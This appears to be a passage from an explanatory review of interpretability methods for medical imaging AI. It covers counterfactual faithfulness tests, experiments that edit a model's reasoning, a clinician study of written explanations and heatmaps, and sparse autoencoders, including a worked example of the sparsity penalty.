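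Other tests change the evidence that an explanation cites. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) has a program list the visual features named in an explanation, edit them in the picture and check whether the model's response changes consistently. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes an object and checks whether the explanations mention it when the answer changes. Failing such a test is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing means only that the edits tried did not reveal a problem. Both methods use everyday pictures, and applying them to X-rays would require removing a finding without leaving traces that could affect the output.

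### Editing the reasoning

The written reasoning affected the answers of two medical models that Bhowal and Mahanta tested. They took each model's reasoning about a radiology image and had another language model change one clinical detail, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent". They then made the original model continue from the altered text as if it had written it. LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the altered text in 73.5% of eligible cases, and Google's MedGemma did so in 61.6%.

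When the researchers instead presented the same text as outside evidence, the rates were 33.3% and 55.9%. A test that only shows a model its edited reasoning can therefore underestimate how much that reasoning matters. Swapping left and right had the least effect in both models, although confusing the two can be serious in medicine.

These results concern how the text affects the answer and don't establish whether the text reflects the image, because a false sentence can determine an answer as effectively as a true one. Replacing the scan with a grey rectangle made both models rely on the text even more.

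### Written explanations in front of clinicians

*Fool Me Once?*, by Kayser and colleagues, tested whether written explanations help people catch errors. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was correct on 70% of them. They saw 20 with the advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order.

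The AI's image network produces the same kind of grid as CheXNet and predicts a finding. A language component then writes an explanation from the grid and that prediction, imitating sentences in radiology reports. The explanation comes after the decision, as in Berkeley's system for the DARPA programme.

Participants liked the text best and ranked heatmaps last. They believed the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the accuracy was the same. But when the advice was wrong, their own accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with the two combined. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When wrong advice came with a relatively correct written explanation, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

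Combining text and heatmaps worked best when good explanations came with correct advice and poor explanations came with wrong advice. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without an explanation. However, clinicians can't identify such cases in advance, and across all cases the four conditions did not differ significantly. Participants took 43.1 seconds per X-ray with both explanations, compared with 36.0 seconds with the advice alone.

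The combination also needs a sound heatmap, which is harder to get from newer models. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether the heatmaps overlapped marked findings more than randomly placed boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every medical vision-language model tested failed at least one of these tests, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

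### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of asking a model to describe its reasoning, researchers can examine its internal numbers. The pathology model studied in *SCALE* (2026) represents each small tile of a microscope slide by 1,536 numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because the model spreads each visual feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list x as a much longer list z, in which most entries should be zero:

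z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

Here, z has 12,288 entries, one for each feature in a "dictionary" that the autoencoder learns. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features:

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average over tiles of

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

Suppose a tile has only two numbers, (4, 3), and the dictionary has features pointing in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder could rebuild the tile exactly from 4 of the first feature and 3 of the second, for a sum of 7, or from 5 of the third feature alone, for a sum of 5. The penalty favours the single feature, which gives a shorter description, but the formula doesn't require that feature to correspond to anything a pathologist would recognise.

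A person or a language model has to name each extracted feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest and proposing a label, such as "fluid around the lung". Another person or model can then check the label by using it to predict which new images will activate the feature. A label can pass this check and still be incomplete. For example, if most images with fluid also show a drain, the feature may respond partly to the drain.

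Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to large medical image models and used a language model to label the resulting features. The features accounted for up to 94.1% of the variation in the models' numerical representations of images. Using only ten features, the researchers recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on later tasks. They could also retrieve matching images through the features by searching in clinical language, which suggests that the labels are informative.

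*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) also applies sparse autoencoders to writing radiology reports, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies them to a language model specialised in radiology. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses them to look for pathology features that remain reliable in new settings. It cites a finding by de Jong and colleagues that current pathology models are not robust to differences between medical centres, a problem similar to that of the pneumonia models that recognised the hospital.

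A good label describes what a feature responds to, but not how the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the feature, convert the result back into the model's internal values and run the rest of the model. If raising "fluid around the lung" makes a report mention fluid and changes nothing else, the label has predicted the effect. If the report also starts mentioning a chest drain, the feature represents more than its label describes. If nothing changes, the model may hold the information without using it for that output. Researchers can't distinguish between these outcomes from reconstruction, retrieval or sensible labels. *SCALE* therefore treats each feature as only a candidate concept.

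In ProtoPNet, a prototype's similarity score is part of the sum that decides the class, so deleting the prototype changes the class score by a known amount. Deleting a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves the original model's output unchanged. Its features are therefore a post-hoc explanation unless a developer builds a new classifier on them, as in the ten-feature test by Wesp and colleagues. That classifier does use the features to decide, but with some loss of performance, and the network that computes the features remains opaque.

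The dictionary is also not unique. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), a paper on grading prostate cancer, cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two hospitals could therefore explain the same model with different lists of concepts, and each list might reconstruct the model's internal values equally well.
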